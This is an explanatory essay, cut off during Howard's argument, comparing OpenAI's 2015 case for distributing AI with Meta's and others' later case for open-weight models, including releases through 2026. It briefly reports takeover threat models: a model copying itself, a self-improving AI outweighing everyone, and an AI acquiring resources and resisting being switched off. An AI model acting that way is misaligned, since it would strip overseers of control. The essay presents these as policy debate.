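# The 2015 case for distributed AI and the later case for open weights

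## What OpenAI's founders argued in 2015

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for ChatGPT, that began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its founders believed that somebody would eventually build machines at least as capable as people, and that the world would be safer if many people had such machines than if one company did, which is why they put "Open" in the name. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook, and a number of writers who distrust centralised power made a similar case for the narrower practice of publishing trained AI models for anyone to download. Much of the reasoning is the same, but in 2015 nobody had a powerful general model to publish.

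### OpenAI and the AI of its day

OpenAI's co-chairs were Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. Ilya Sutskever came from Google to be research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. In its launch announcement of 11 December, OpenAI (2015) reported commitments of $1 billion from Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and others, and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce a much bigger number so as not to sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. In a post about its legal dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) said the non-profit had actually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

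The excitement in 2015 was about deep learning, in which a programmer sets up a neural network, a large web of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure adjusts those numbers, example after example, until the network gives the right outputs. By then such networks were good at recognising objects in photographs, transcribing speech and translating between languages. Brockman and Sutskever, who wrote the announcement, called the systems of the day "impressive but narrow". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) described even a toddler's intelligence as still a long way off. Sutskever also told Musk in a private email of February 2016 that the field was doing badly with language and lacked key ideas for building human-level AI. OpenAI (2024) released the email in a second post about the dispute.

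A model's weights are its adjustable numbers. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, usually without the training data or the full training code. People can run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do, and can train it further to change its behavior. The developer cannot recall the copies. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface (a channel through which other software sends requests). The developer can log those requests, refuse some of them, ban a user or withdraw the model. "Open source" is an older term for software whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. People also use it loosely for open-weight models, although the weights alone are not enough to rebuild the model from scratch.

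OpenAI's founders hardly mentioned weights in what they promised to share. Their announcement mentions papers, blog posts, code and patents. In 2016 OpenAI told the US tax authority that sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission" and that it would release software under open source licences, according to the Associated Press's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Other people would still have to build and train their own systems using the knowledge and tools OpenAI offered.

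### The emails of May and June 2015

In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit, Altman wrote that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google was the obvious front-runner, having bought the London laboratory DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, staffed with many of the top 50 or so people in the field. A non-profit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, the researchers would get start-up-style pay if the project worked, and the project would support regulation. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

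In an email on 24 June, Altman proposed that the laboratory create the first general AI, a system that can do most intellectual tasks, and use it for individual empowerment, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". He did not explain in the email why it seemed safest. Safety was to be a first-class requirement. He proposed five governors: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five governors would decide what that meant when it was not obvious. Musk agreed to everything.

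In May Altman had given a reason for entering the race to build AI. His June proposal was an odd plan for spreading power, since it would have put the technology in the hands of five rich men. It committed nobody to publishing anything, and he expected "an ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source and which to keep back. At this stage he wanted to distribute the use of AI while leaving control with the foundation.

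The language had changed by the time the founders were drafting their announcement. On 8 December Musk sent Altman an opening that said the organisation would spread AI technology as broadly as possible, so that power over it did not become too concentrated. Altman's redraft, about an hour later, kept both points. The published text drops the line about concentration but keeps the belief that AI should extend individual human wills and that people should have it broadly and evenly. Brockman and Sutskever added a separate argument for the laboratory itself. They wrote that because nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

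### The interview with Steven Levy

Musk and Altman gave the fullest public statement of the case in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy at the launch. Within a week, the blogger Alexander (2015) quoted its main exchanges in *Should AI Be Open?* to attack them.

Musk described two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number, and sided with the first. He thought it would be better still if each AI could be tied to some person's will. Altman contrasted AI that everyone could have with a single entity vastly more powerful than any human. When Levy asked whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence, Altman said he expected it would, but that everyone would be able to use it, whereas otherwise perhaps only Google could. People who adapted the work would not have to share their versions.

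Then Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil, the would-be world conqueror of the *Austin Powers* films. Musk called this an excellent question that they had debated quite a bit. Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise restrain the occasional villain. But if the world had a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, he argued, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk said more bluntly that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, because then no person or small group would have it as a superpower. A reader quoted his remark that month in *Introducing OpenAI*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong.

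Altman gave Levy a fairly modest answer. He thought a world with many AIs was more likely to survive one villain than a world with one dominant AI was. He did not claim that Dr. Evil would gain nothing from OpenAI's work, or that a world full of AIs would be safe. Anyone who rejects his answer therefore also has to address the risks of a world with one dominant AI. The answer also depends on several further beliefs that Altman left unstated.

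### The five premises

The founders never set out their argument as a list. Pieced together from the emails, the announcement and the interview, it has five premises.

| Premise | What it holds | The founders' words |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitability premise | Someone will build advanced AI, and it will spread, whatever any one group does. | "If it's going to happen anyway" (Altman to Musk, May 2015) |
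| Concentration premise | The chief danger is that one company, state or small group controls the strongest AI. | "not be concentrated in the hands of the few" (Altman's draft, 8 December 2015) |
| Distribution premise | Publishing AI work gives other people a real share of the power it confers. | "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone" (Altman to Levy) |
| Counterbalance premise | Many AIs in many hands will contain the few that people misuse or that go wrong. | "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors" (Altman to Levy) |
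| Controllability premise | Those who hold an advanced AI can make it do what they intend. | "an extension of individual human wills" (launch announcement) |

The inevitability premise comes first because it rules out the simplest alternative, not building advanced AI. If restraint by one group changes nothing, the only open question is who gets the technology, and under the concentration premise a single owner is the worst answer. Those two premises support the position in Altman's May email, but they don't support openness, since they would justify any laboratory more trustworthy than Google, including one that published nothing. To argue for openness, the founders also needed the distribution premise, because without it publication would not change the balance of power. Even then, a wide spread of power would be fairer but not necessarily safer unless the counterbalance premise also holds.

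The inevitability premise combines two claims, that someone will build advanced AI and that it will also spread by itself. In 2015 the founders asserted only the first. The second is in tension with the rest of their argument, because if AI reaches everyone regardless, a monopoly will not last long and publishing only speeds up the spread. Musk adopted something like the second claim in July 2017, when he forwarded an article about China's plans to lead the world in AI and wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He offered this as a possible reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and replied that the path had to lead to a for-profit company and eventually a government project. So expecting AI to spread can lead people to favour secrecy as easily as openness.

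The founders held most stubbornly to the premise that concentrated power over AI is dangerous, at least when arguing with each other. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress, and that it would be very bad news if its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. When Musk asked for control of a planned for-profit arm in 2017, Brockman and Sutskever raised the same worry about him. They argued that the point of OpenAI was to avoid an AI dictatorship, so it made no sense to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose. People can fear concentrated power and still keep their research secret, which is roughly the position OpenAI ended up in.

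Whether publishing research shares power depends on what is scarce. In February 2016 Sutskever thought it was ideas. He told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people, and that large clusters of computers helped but mattered less. If he was right, a published paper gives competitors what they lack, and the distribution premise looks reasonable. Sutskever abandoned this view within eighteen months. In June 2017 he reported that academic laboratories had once been able to compete with Google because a big cluster let its owner run more experiments, but not larger ones. Now hundreds of processors could work on a single experiment, and the smallest cluster that kept a laboratory competitive had grown 10 to 100 times. A month later he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors (the chips used for training) to 5,000, and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". If power depends on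 compute, meaning the chips and electricity needed to train and run models, then publishing the science gives most readers very little power.

Altman's analogy with good and bad humans supports the counterbalance premise only if the agents are roughly equal. Brockman made this condition explicit in March 2016, in answers he drafted for a fact-checker at *Wired* magazine. He wrote that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep a bad actor in check, though he would not claim to have all the answers. That condition fails if everyone has the same code but very different amounts of hardware. The premise also requires that a defender can stop an equally strong attacker. One LessWrong reader immediately denied this, arguing that not every attack has a defence.

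Altman hardly argued for the controllability premise, though the other premises depend heavily on it. A monopoly on AI is frightening, in the way he meant, because the monopolist can use it, and the many AIs of ordinary people are reassuring because they do what those people want. His reply to Levy covered two dangers, a villain who takes over the one great AI and a great AI that goes wrong on its own. The other AIs must be obedient to protect people from either. In the second case, they must be obedient even though another AI has just turned out not to be. This is harder to believe if they all descend from the same published design and may share its faults, whereas criminals and police do not usually have the same defect.

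### Reservations, and an early retreat

The founders had doubts about unlimited openness before they had published anything. On 20 November 2015 Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. It is unclear whether the rule took effect. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities, includes a certificate of incorporation from 8 December 2015 under which the non-profit will "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The table of contents of the attached bylaws lists no section on releases, though a broader section could contain such a clause.

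A similar hedge appears in some copies of the launch announcement. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, gives a version that describes AI as something to distribute as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review quoted the same words from OpenAI's website the next day. But the quotation in SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and others spend $1B on establishing not-for-profit artificial intelligence firm* (2015), from 13 December, ends at "as possible", and so does the text on OpenAI's website now. It is not clear when or why "safely" was removed. The word matters to the argument because including it grants that some kinds of distribution would be unsafe, and then somebody has to decide which. Under Altman's plan, the board would decide, giving a handful of people the power to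 withhold advanced AI from everyone else. The concentration premise is a warning against this sort of arrangement, and the founders do not seem to have discussed the conflict in the emails that are now public.

At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The private emails support Savitt's claim, since Altman had told Musk from June 2015 onwards that some work might stay closed. But Altman told Levy publicly that everyone would get anything the group developed, without mentioning any such exception.

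The retreat from openness began three weeks after the launch. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded to his colleagues a message from a correspondent who thought their approach dangerous and linked to Alexander's essay. In a reply that Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog, Sutskever conceded that if there were a "hard takeoff", a very fast jump from modest to superhuman ability, and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. As AI came closer, he wrote, it would make sense "to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI had written of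 spreading AI in its launch announcement, but by August 2017, in its California registration papers, it was writing of spreading AI's benefits as widely as possible. In 2019 it at first released only a small version of GPT-2, a model that continues any text it receives, citing the risk of misuse. It then published larger versions in stages, ending with the full weights that November. It never published the weights of the much larger GPT-3. From 2020 customers sent their text to OpenAI's computers through a programming interface and received text back, and the company kept its new language models closed in this way until it returned to open weights in 2025.

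## Meta's 2024 case for open weights and what the companies did afterwards

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, a family of open-weight language models, the largest of which has 405 billion weights. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, published a letter alongside it, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Unlike Altman and Musk in 2015, whose laboratory had not yet produced anything, Zuckerberg was defending an existing product, which he called the first open model to match the leading closed ones. He had to explain both why releasing it was safe and why a public company would give it away.

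### The steps of the letter

Zuckerberg opened by comparing AI to the history of Unix, an operating system. Large technology companies once each had their own closed version of it. Linux, a free alternative whose code anyone could change, was at first only cheaper and more flexible, but later became more advanced and more secure than its closed rivals. It now runs most cloud servers and phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to develop the same way. Llama 2 had been a generation behind the best models in 2023, Llama 3 was competitive with them, and he expected Llama to lead the industry from 2025.

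Zuckerberg's argument gives the distribution premise a new mechanism. OpenAI's founders thought that publishing their work would let others build on it. Zuckerberg added that a shared product improves faster than private ones, so the people who rely on it end up with the best version. His comparison with Linux is loose, though. Linux programmers send their improvements back into one common body of code, whereas Meta trained each Llama model itself, and changes people made to their downloaded copies did not automatically carry over into the next one. Linux's licence also treats all users alike, while Llama 3.1's required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, a threshold that only Meta's largest rivals were likely to reach.

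The letter contains the concentration premise almost as OpenAI's founders had drafted it. Zuckerberg wrote that open source would keep power out of the hands of a small number of companies and spread the technology more evenly and safely. The danger he described was mostly a market in which a few suppliers do well and start-ups, universities and small businesses miss out, which is less extreme than the danger Altman had described, a single AI vastly stronger than everything else.

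Zuckerberg then divided the possible harms into unintentional and intentional ones. Unintentional harm is harm an AI system causes against the wishes of the people running it, and he included everything from bad health advice to a model that copies itself or pursues a goal in a way that harms humanity. Intentional harm is harm somebody uses a model to do. He thought most people's worries about AI, including most of the catastrophic ones, were about unintentional harm, and that openness reduces it because outsiders can examine the model. Altman had instead proposed using other AIs to deal with one that went wrong. Zuckerberg spent one paragraph on unintentional harm and the rest of his safety argument on people who misuse AI systems that do as they are told, so he relied on the controllability premise as heavily as Altman had.

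Zuckerberg proposed search engines as the baseline for judging intentional harm. Models learn from information already on the internet, so the first question is whether a model enables more harm than someone could do with what a search engine quickly turns up. This is a simple version of a marginal risk test, where marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what existing tools already allow. It matches none of the five premises, because in 2015 there was no powerful model to compare with a search engine.

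The test is in some tension with the distribution premise. If a model gives an attacker nothing they couldn't get from Google, it probably doesn't give anyone else much new power in that field either. Both claims can still be true of the same release, because a model can be very useful for writing software and useless for making poisons. But somebody then has to check the claims field by field, and check again for each stronger model. Zuckerberg expected the test to stop protecting people eventually. He conceded that individuals might one day use AI to devise entirely new harms from public information, and he offered a different argument for that situation.

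### Larger institutions against smaller villains

Zuckerberg's argument about the balance of power was that a world with widely deployed AI would be better, because larger actors could then check smaller bad ones. He gave the example of Meta's social networks, where the company's stronger AI systems catch less sophisticated attackers, who often use smaller ones. If everyone has "similar generations of models", he wrote, governments and institutions with more compute will be able to check bad actors with less.

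This changes the counterbalance premise considerably, because the 2015 version relied on many actors of about equal capability to contain the few, while the 2024 version relied on large actors to contain small ones. Zuckerberg in effect split capability into the model and the compute that runs it. Open weights give everyone the same model, so his argument works only if the large actors continue to have more compute.

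A rough formula makes the dependence plain. Suppose that what an actor can do with AI is the quality of its model multiplied by its compute, and that stopping an attack takes k times as much effort as launching one. If both sides have the same model, its quality cancels out, and the defender succeeds when

defender's compute > k × attacker's compute.

If the two sides have equal compute, a lone defender fails whenever k is greater than 1. Altman's version could avoid this only if many defenders pooled their efforts. Zuckerberg's version can survive a k of 10 or even 100, as long as the defender's compute advantage is larger than k. This improvement partly meets the objection that LessWrong readers raised in 2015, although no amount of compute helps against an attack that has no defence. But Zuckerberg gave up much of the original hope, because his safeguard requires governments and large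 companies to have more compute than ordinary people. They would therefore keep most of their power even though everyone gets the model.

The compute also has to be available to whoever runs the network that needs protecting. Meta owns its social networks, sees what happens on them and can delete an account immediately. A hospital or a town's water company has no large cluster, and the government has one but does not normally monitor their networks.

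Zuckerberg's condition of "similar generations" is also only second best for containing small villains. Defenders would be safer if they had this year's model and the villains had last year's, and a company with a closed model could try to arrange that by choosing its customers. The condition does guard against the opposite case, in which attackers have the better model because nobody would sell it to the defenders. But to justify publishing the weights, Zuckerberg also needs the concentration premise, as a reason why a company should not decide who counts as a defender.

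A hostile state, an oppressive government or a ruthless company may have more compute than anyone trying to stop it, and giving everyone the same model does not reduce its lead. Zuckerberg saw this problem for hostile states and made a separate argument about China. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, as some people hoped, because America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are nowhere near able to prevent the theft. (The largest Llama takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it would need a high-capacity drive.) He thought closing all models would probably leave the best ones with only a few big companies and America's adversaries.

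Here Zuckerberg used a form of the inevitability premise that the founders left out in 2015, that AI will spread whatever its makers do. Musk had drawn the opposite lesson from China in 2017. Zuckerberg's reasoning shows that secrets leak, but not that secrecy is worthless. A thief may fail or take months, and gets only the version available at the time, whereas a published model reaches every adversary on the first day. Publication is the better choice only if that delay is worth less than what allies and small users would lose if the model were kept closed. And if compute determines which of two holders of the same model has the advantage, access to chips matters more than access to weights.

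In 2024, Zuckerberg said almost nothing about what happens if a large company or a government at home turns bad. He argued in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay about superintelligence (AI beyond human ability) dated 10 August 2026, that several large institutions would restrain each other, as companies and states do now. He wanted several leading laboratories whose models have different values, so that they could check each other, and a balance of power that favours individuals over institutions.

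He also described how this could fail. An AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute. Zuckerberg proposed that Meta and like-minded companies build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while still devoting most of it to users' own goals. The public would then have to rely on a few very large companies to keep that commitment, which is close to the situation he had warned against.

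The 2026 essay also loosened the condition that attackers and defenders have similar models. Zuckerberg now wrote that defenders would have more compute and "in some cases" more advanced models. He proposed that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models so that its engineers could fix weaknesses in critical systems before the public release. He evidently accepted that a head start for defenders was worth having, but he still opposed delaying releases to create one. The technology newsletter Platformer objected to the whole approach, arguing that he had redefined AI safety as a matter of who holds power when the more pressing worry was whether anyone could control the systems.

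### Meta's business reasons

Zuckerberg devoted a section of the 2024 letter to why openness suited Meta. The company had spent years building apps for phones that Apple controls, and he complained about Apple's fees and the features it had blocked. He did not want to depend on a competitor for AI in the same way. He argued that Llama could become a reliable alternative only if other companies built tools and chips around it, which they were unlikely to do for a closed model. He did not think Meta was giving away much of a lead, because its competitors were close behind anyway. He also noted that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs, because suppliers had standardised on them.

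His remaining reason was that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. Releasing Llama for free therefore did not reduce its revenue, whereas OpenAI would have lost a lot of revenue by doing the same with GPT-4.

These reasons were plausible, and they made the policy easier to believe in than a declaration of goodwill would have. But they depended on Meta being behind the leaders and having no model to sell. If Meta had the best model, releasing the weights would put its lead at risk, and if it charged for access, its free weights would compete with its paid service. OpenAI, as a non-profit, had promised to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. That promise gave the public a moral claim on OpenAI that it never had on Meta, but the claim proved to be of little use once OpenAI closed its models.

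Besides avoiding dependence on others, Meta had an interest in Llama becoming the standard, because other companies would then be building on its design. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI was important. But he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI systems of its design, even fully open ones (*Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026). He wanted as much competition as possible. On this view, a company can keep a good deal of power when its model is widely distributed. Neither the founders in 2015 nor Zuckerberg in 2024 discussed this possibility.

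### What Meta released and what it kept

Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company, xAI, have all published model weights since the start of 2024, but they have usually had a stronger model that they did not publish.

| Date | Company | Weights published | Stronger model held back at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | xAI | Grok-1 | Grok-1.5, announced eleven days later |
| July 2024 | Meta | Llama 3.1 | None announced |
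| April 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Llama 4 Behemoth, still in training |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5, launched two days later |
| August 2025 | xAI | Grok 2.5 | Grok 4 |
| August 2026 | Meta | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark 1.2 |
| October 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark Open | Muse Wonder |

In all of these releases except Llama 3.1, the model that Zuckerberg wrote his letter for, the public got a smaller or older model while the company went on to sell or develop a better one. Whether everyone then has "similar generations of models" depends on how large the gap is between the two.

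Zuckerberg's forecast that Llama would lead the industry from 2025 did not come true. Jewish World Review reported in August 2026 that the Llama models had failed to impress Silicon Valley, and that Meta had hired new researchers, set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs and given priority to models it could keep closed and charge for. Meta now had something to sell, so the reason Zuckerberg had given for being able to release its models openly no longer held.

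Zuckerberg announced a more cautious policy on 30 July 2025 in *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter published by Meta. He wrote that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared with the world as broadly as possible, but that it would raise new safety concerns and Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to release less. Zuckerberg had already expressed some caution in April 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing models if their abilities changed in a way that made releasing them irresponsible. He left that reservation out of his July 2024 letter.

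Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, its new line of models. By then, companies had both safety and business reasons to keep weights closed, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the retreat from open weights.

In the August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg promised to resume releasing "some" open models. On the same day Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model trained to imitate the larger Muse Spark 1.2. According to ICTbusiness, it runs on a single consumer graphics card and has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and change it with few restrictions. On 15 October Meta released a bigger model. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the model as having 816 billion weights and fitting on two high-end Apple desktop computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. Meta said the model had met its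 own framework's safety thresholds for release. The model's licence has "limited commercial terms" under which many developers, though evidently not all, pay nothing.

Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that by then Meta had launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced system that it intended to keep proprietary. This does not strictly contradict the essay. Zuckerberg had called it the most dangerous scenario for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, and selling access to a closed model is not quite the same. But it does show that by distribution he now meant mainly a service on Meta's computers, with open weights as a supplement. The service the essay promises has a free version for billions of people, an auction for those who want to pay for more compute, and a private mode that even Meta cannot look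 into.

This resembles what Altman had in mind in 2015, including a board with a say over releases. Zuckerberg wrote that nobody, himself included, should decide alone how superintelligence reaches the public. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. A board is an improvement on one man, but the arrangement still conflicts with the concentration premise, as Altman's plan did.

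### OpenAI's return to open weights

OpenAI had considered an open release well before it made one, for reasons that have little to do with the 2015 argument. On 1 October 2022 Altman emailed the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability, a British start-up known for its open image generator, or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded. Willison (2026) quoted the email after it came out in Musk's lawsuit. Altman's proposal conflicts with the distribution premise, since he wanted to publish partly to keep competitors weak. It could well have worked, because investors have little reason to fund a model if people can already get a similar one for free.

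OpenAI released no such language model at the time. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best public model at reasoning. Eleven days later, on 31 January, Altman answered questions on Reddit. An AFP report in Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), made his phrase famous, but his full answer, which Willison (2025) reproduced, is more guarded. Altman said he personally thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed, and that it was not the highest priority.

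OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) presents the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, two models released on 5 August under the Apache 2.0 licence. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller commercial models, on tests of reasoning, and it runs on a single data-centre graphics processor. The smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Before releasing them, OpenAI tried to train the larger one for misuse, as an attacker might, and judged the result acceptable. It said that open models "complement" its hosted ones, which it recommended to anyone who wanted images, built-in tools or easy integration with its platform.

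In a companion piece, *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), OpenAI described its aim as AI that is available to the many and "not concentrated in the hands of the few". The wording is nearly the same as in Altman's 2015 draft, but by 2025 OpenAI was itself one of the few. The company also gave a national reason that was missing in 2015: open models made in the United States would help spread "democratic AI rails".

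OpenAI signed a broader statement in July 2026. The Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models. On 24 July a group of companies published the statement, a letter against premature restrictions on open models. The original version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories, including Meta but not OpenAI. OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists both, and had more than 270 names by 3 August. Anthropic, another maker of closed models, did not sign, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban.

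OpenAI gave up little by signing the letter. The signatories ask governments to leave open models alone and to fund shared resources such as compute for researchers, but they don't commit to publishing anything themselves. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that all the companies speaking against the ban had a business interest in doing so. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Replit, which builds its services on other companies' models, wants cheap ones. She suggested that OpenAI was worried about the government dictating which models a company may offer. The administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market the month before. OpenAI could therefore support other people's freedom to publish while keeping its own best work closed, so its signature is weak evidence of whether it still holds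 its founders' 2015 view.

### Musk and the Grok models

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and its models are called Grok. At the end of February 2024 he sued OpenAI, complaining among other things that it had abandoned openness, and on 17 March xAI published the weights of Grok-1 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The model had 314 billion weights and had finished its initial training the previous October. xAI released it without the further training that turns such a model into a usable chatbot.

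When Musk launched Grok 3 in February 2025, he said xAI would open the previous version of its model once the next one was fully out. xAI published Grok 2.5 that August, when it was already selling Grok 4. Its licence was stricter than Grok-1's because it forbade using the model to train other AI models. Microsoft's list of signatories to the July 2026 letter includes SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which owned xAI by then.

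Under this policy, the public gets only models that xAI has already replaced. An older model may be enough for a start-up that wants to avoid paying for access, but it does less to prevent the danger Musk described to Levy, in which one person or a small group has AI as a superpower. That superpower would come from the newest model, which xAI keeps for itself.

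## The decentralist case for open weights

Zuckerberg and Musk ran companies, and how much they published varied with their position in the market. Other writers defended open weights chiefly as a limit on power. Most of them wrote in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, when governments had begun to discuss licences and safety standards for the strongest models. Altman and Musk had feared Google, whereas these writers feared that a government trying to protect the public would reserve the technology for the companies already ahead.

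### Andreessen and the AI cartel

Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he dismissed four of five common fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, flood society with harmful speech, take all the jobs or cause ruinous inequality. He accepted the fifth, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things.

His answer to that fear has three premises. Nobody can stop AI from spreading, because it is mathematics and code that anyone can learn from free courses, and stopping it would take a world government that monitors every computer. The law already forbids almost everything a criminal might do with AI. The abilities that help a criminal also help the people who work to prevent crime. He concluded that society should keep AI legal and use it for cyberdefence, biological defence and the hunt for terrorists.

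A second argument explains why Andreessen wanted open source in particular. Economists speak of "Baptists and bootleggers", after the sincere campaigners for Prohibition and the smugglers who profited from it. In his version, sincere reformers supply the moral case for regulation, and then big companies turn the rules to their own advantage. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers presented it as a curb on banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks grew much larger after it passed. He expected AI regulation to create a cartel in the same way. His plan, as The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarises it, would let companies of every size build aggressively, give the big ones no government protection, and let open-source AI spread without barriers.

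Andreessen kept the inevitability premise, including the claim that AI will spread by itself. He relied on police and security specialists more than on ordinary users as a counterbalance, a position closer to Zuckerberg's than to Altman's in 2015. He also openly defended the controllability premise, writing that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

But he narrowed the concentration premise to a worry about cartels. He thought that in a free market, the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to everyone, and he cited Microsoft's and Google's free chatbots as evidence that this was already happening. If he was right, people need open weights mainly as insurance against bad regulation.

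The question Andreessen raised about other people's interests also applies to him. His firm invests in AI companies. When Fortune (2023) reported his charge that lobbyists wanted to protect big companies from open source, it added that he had been an early investor in Facebook and a member of its board. Such interests don't refute his arguments or his opponents'.

His position on China is harder to defend. He called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of all and wanted the West to stay ahead, but letting open source spread freely gives Chinese laboratories whatever American ones publish. By October 2025, Anjney Midha, a partner at his firm, thought China was dominating open-source AI, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’*. Midha still thought American laboratories could recover.

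The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs posted Andreessen's essay with critical notes. He accused Andreessen of a bait and switch for calling AI a mere machine when answering people's fears but describing it as patient and compassionate when praising it. This is a fair criticism of the rhetoric, but a tutoring program can seem patient without having any motives.

A more serious objection is that a machine doesn't need human motives to be dangerous. Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum (a blockchain, or shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central operator), raised it in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay prompted by a later manifesto of Andreessen's. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. So even if AI has no goals of its own, a very capable system could acquire resources and stop people from switching it off once they give it a harmless-sounding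 goal. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence.

### Howard on who gets the full model

Andreessen offered free chatbots as evidence that everyone was getting AI. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, thought a chatbot was a poor substitute for the model behind it. He had already argued, in Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it. In July 2023, his *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) turned this argument into a case against regulating the development of models. It was a response to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

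His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can serve any purpose, so no one can guarantee that it will do no harm.
2. A developer who must give such a guarantee can do so only by keeping the full model private and offering the public a narrow service.
3. People with the full model can retrain it, study its insides and use it to build the next one, so they will pull ahead of people who have only the service.
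4. If AI becomes enormously powerful, that gap becomes a gap in power over society, and everyone who wants power will try to buy, steal or infiltrate their way to the full model.
5. Regulating development therefore leaves the strongest AI with rich organisations and thieves, and takes it away from everyone else.

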